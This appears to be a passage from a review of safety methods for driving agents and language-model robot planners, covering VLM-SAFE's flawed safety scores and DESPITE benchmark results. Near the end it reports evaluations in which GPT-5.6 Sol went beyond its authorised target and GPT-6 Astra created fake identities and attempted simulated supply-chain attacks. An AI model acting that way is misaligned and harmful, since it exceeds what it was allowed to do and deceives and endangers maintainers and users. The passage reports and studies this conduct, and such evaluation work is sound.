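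An error can also stay hidden until the surroundings change. DROPJ still drove adequately when Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the colour of only the road or only the grass, but it drove much worse when they changed both. They think the reward model had learned that the car should be on grey and not on green. Every answer in training was consistent with that rule, so no test on the original track would have exposed it.

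Adding potholes and other cars required 1,500 pairs of clips and a weight for each hazard. Lowering the weight on one hazard generally made the agent more careful about the others, but lowering the weight on hitting other cars also made it hit more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them.

### VLM-SAFE: a vision-language model as judge

A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, can label far more scenes than a person has time to. *VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used one to score recorded scenes from a driving simulator. The model received the car's speed and the view through the windscreen, and returned a safety score α between 0 and 1. It was instructed to give an empty highway 1.0, a red light 0.3 and an imminent crash 0.1 or below.

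A DreamerV3 world model then learned to predict the score along with reward and cost. In training the driving policy, each recorded action has the weight

(ε + (1 − ε) α) · exp(β A),

where A is how much more reward the action earns than usual, β sets how strongly that matters and ε is a small minimum. With ε = 0.1, the first factor is 0.91 in a scene with a score of 0.9 and 0.19 in a scene with a score of 0.1. The policy therefore learns much less from reward in dangerous scenes.

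The score is the same for every action in a scene, so the policy cannot learn from it that braking for a pedestrian is safer than accelerating. The policy has to learn that from the cost, which VLM-SAFE still computes with a hand-written formula that combines collision risk, time to collision, distance to other objects and drift out of the lane. The vision-language model supplements this cost.

Qu and colleagues tested the additions one at a time. Each of the first three columns shows the average episode cost.

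| Task | DreamerV3 | With a cost constraint | With constraint and safety score | Routes completed, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-lane road | 22.2 | 21.6 | 18.8 | 20% |
| Lane merge | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 26% |
| Left turn | 1.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 52% |
| Navigation | 51.6 | 46.4 | 42.1 | 1% |
| Right turn | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 19% |
| Roundabout | 5.8 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 8% |

Adding the score lowered the average cost on all six tasks compared with the constraint alone, but on several the reduction was smaller than the variation between runs. The full system was no safer than plain DreamerV3 on either turning task. It also exceeded its cost limit of 10 on two tasks and seldom reached its destination.

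The score generally fell as the hand-written cost rose, but it was unexpectedly high when a crash was imminent or had already happened, which is when accuracy mattered most. Qu and colleagues blame the limits of the vision-language model and its front camera view, which does not show a car hitting the vehicle from behind. Their expert-driven recordings also contained few crashes. They corrected these scores by capping them at 0.4, the score for a yellow light in their instructions, whenever the hand-written cost exceeded 0.9.

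These errors would have been harder to notice without the hand-written cost. The policy would have learned from reward almost as strongly in crash scenes as in ordinary traffic, and an evaluation based on the same scores would have rated those scenes as fairly safe.

### Language models as planners

Some robots have no learned cost. A language model chooses a sequence of actions, such as "open the drawer" and "put the knife in the drawer", and a separate controller carries them out. The language model must infer what could cause harm.

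To test this, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called DESPITE, described in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*. Its 12,279 tasks draw on household planning problems, hospital injury records and a database of social norms. In one example, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving it on the table achieves the goal but counts as dangerous, while putting it in a drawer counts as safe.

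Each task in DESPITE contains a formal rule for when an action causes harm, written by a language model and reviewed by at least one person. The tested model receives the facts, such as that a child is near the table, but not the rule. DESPITE therefore has a cost function, but uses it only for scoring.

Zhang and colleagues ran 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks and measured how often each produced a workable plan (F), a workable and safe plan (S), and a plan that avoided danger whether or not it worked (SI, for "safety intention"). The table shows some of the results.

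| Model | Workable plans (F) | Plans that avoid danger (SI) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5% | 41.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 51.5% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.7% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 99.6% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% |

Gemini-3-Pro-Preview planned best, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. Five models produced workable plans on more than 90% of tasks, but the share of those plans that were safe ranged from 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 81% for GPT-5, so near-perfect planning is evidently a poor guide to how careful a model is.

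Across the 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size went with 26.8 percentage points more workable plans but only 4.5 points more plans that avoided danger. Across all 23 models, the rate of safe and workable plans was close to the product of the other two measures:

S ≈ F × SI.

A model that plans twice as well at the same SI therefore completes twice as many tasks safely and twice as many dangerously. This resembles WMPO's results on SafeLIBERO, where the robot completed more tasks but the share without a collision stayed the same.

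SI may overstate how safe weak planners are, because a plan can avoid danger by doing very little. Under the published definition, an empty plan counts as safe, much like the robot that satisfies its cost limit by not moving. Zhang and colleagues found no errors in SI among workable plans, and people who inspected 50 plans agreed with the SI results. But a 3-billion-parameter model scored 41% while almost never producing a workable plan, and incomplete plans may account for part of that score. If so, danger avoidance improves more with model size than the trend suggests. This problem does not explain the wide spread in SI among the best planners.

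SI measures only what the plan does, although Zhang and colleagues call it a measure of safety awareness. A model that puts the knife on the table gets the same score whether or not it identified the knife as dangerous.

Long plans were harder to get right but only slightly more likely to be dangerous. Dangerous plans were more common when the safe plan needed extra steps, and when the harm was social, such as a breach of privacy. Adding irrelevant actions to the task description lowered SI by an average of 10.9 points across seven models, so planners may be less safe in a cluttered home than on the benchmark.

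### Whether newer models are more careful

DESPITE offers some evidence that training can make planners more careful. GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, all proprietary models that reason before answering, avoided danger on 71% to 81% of tasks, compared with 38% to 57% for the open models. Reasoning may contribute, since it raised DeepSeek's SI by about 10 points, nearly as much as the hundredfold increase in size from the smallest Llama model to the largest did. But DeepSeek with reasoning still scored below the three proprietary models, whose developers have not published enough about their training to explain the difference.

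Gemini-3-Pro-Preview scored 71.6%, slightly below the older Gemini-2.5-Pro's 73.7%, so a later release is not always more careful. Zhang and colleagues ran the proprietary models in November 2025, so their results do not cover models released since.

For more recent models, the evidence comes from computer security and is mixed. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. But Socket adds that OpenAI's system card describes independent evaluations in which Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated supply-chain attacks against open-source maintainers. Supply-chain attacks reach their victims through software they rely on.

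These findings come from different tests, and a model that stays within its target in one may still overstep in another. Neither model is a world-model agent trained under a cost limit, so the tests don't measure how well SafeDreamer's or SPOWL's methods work.
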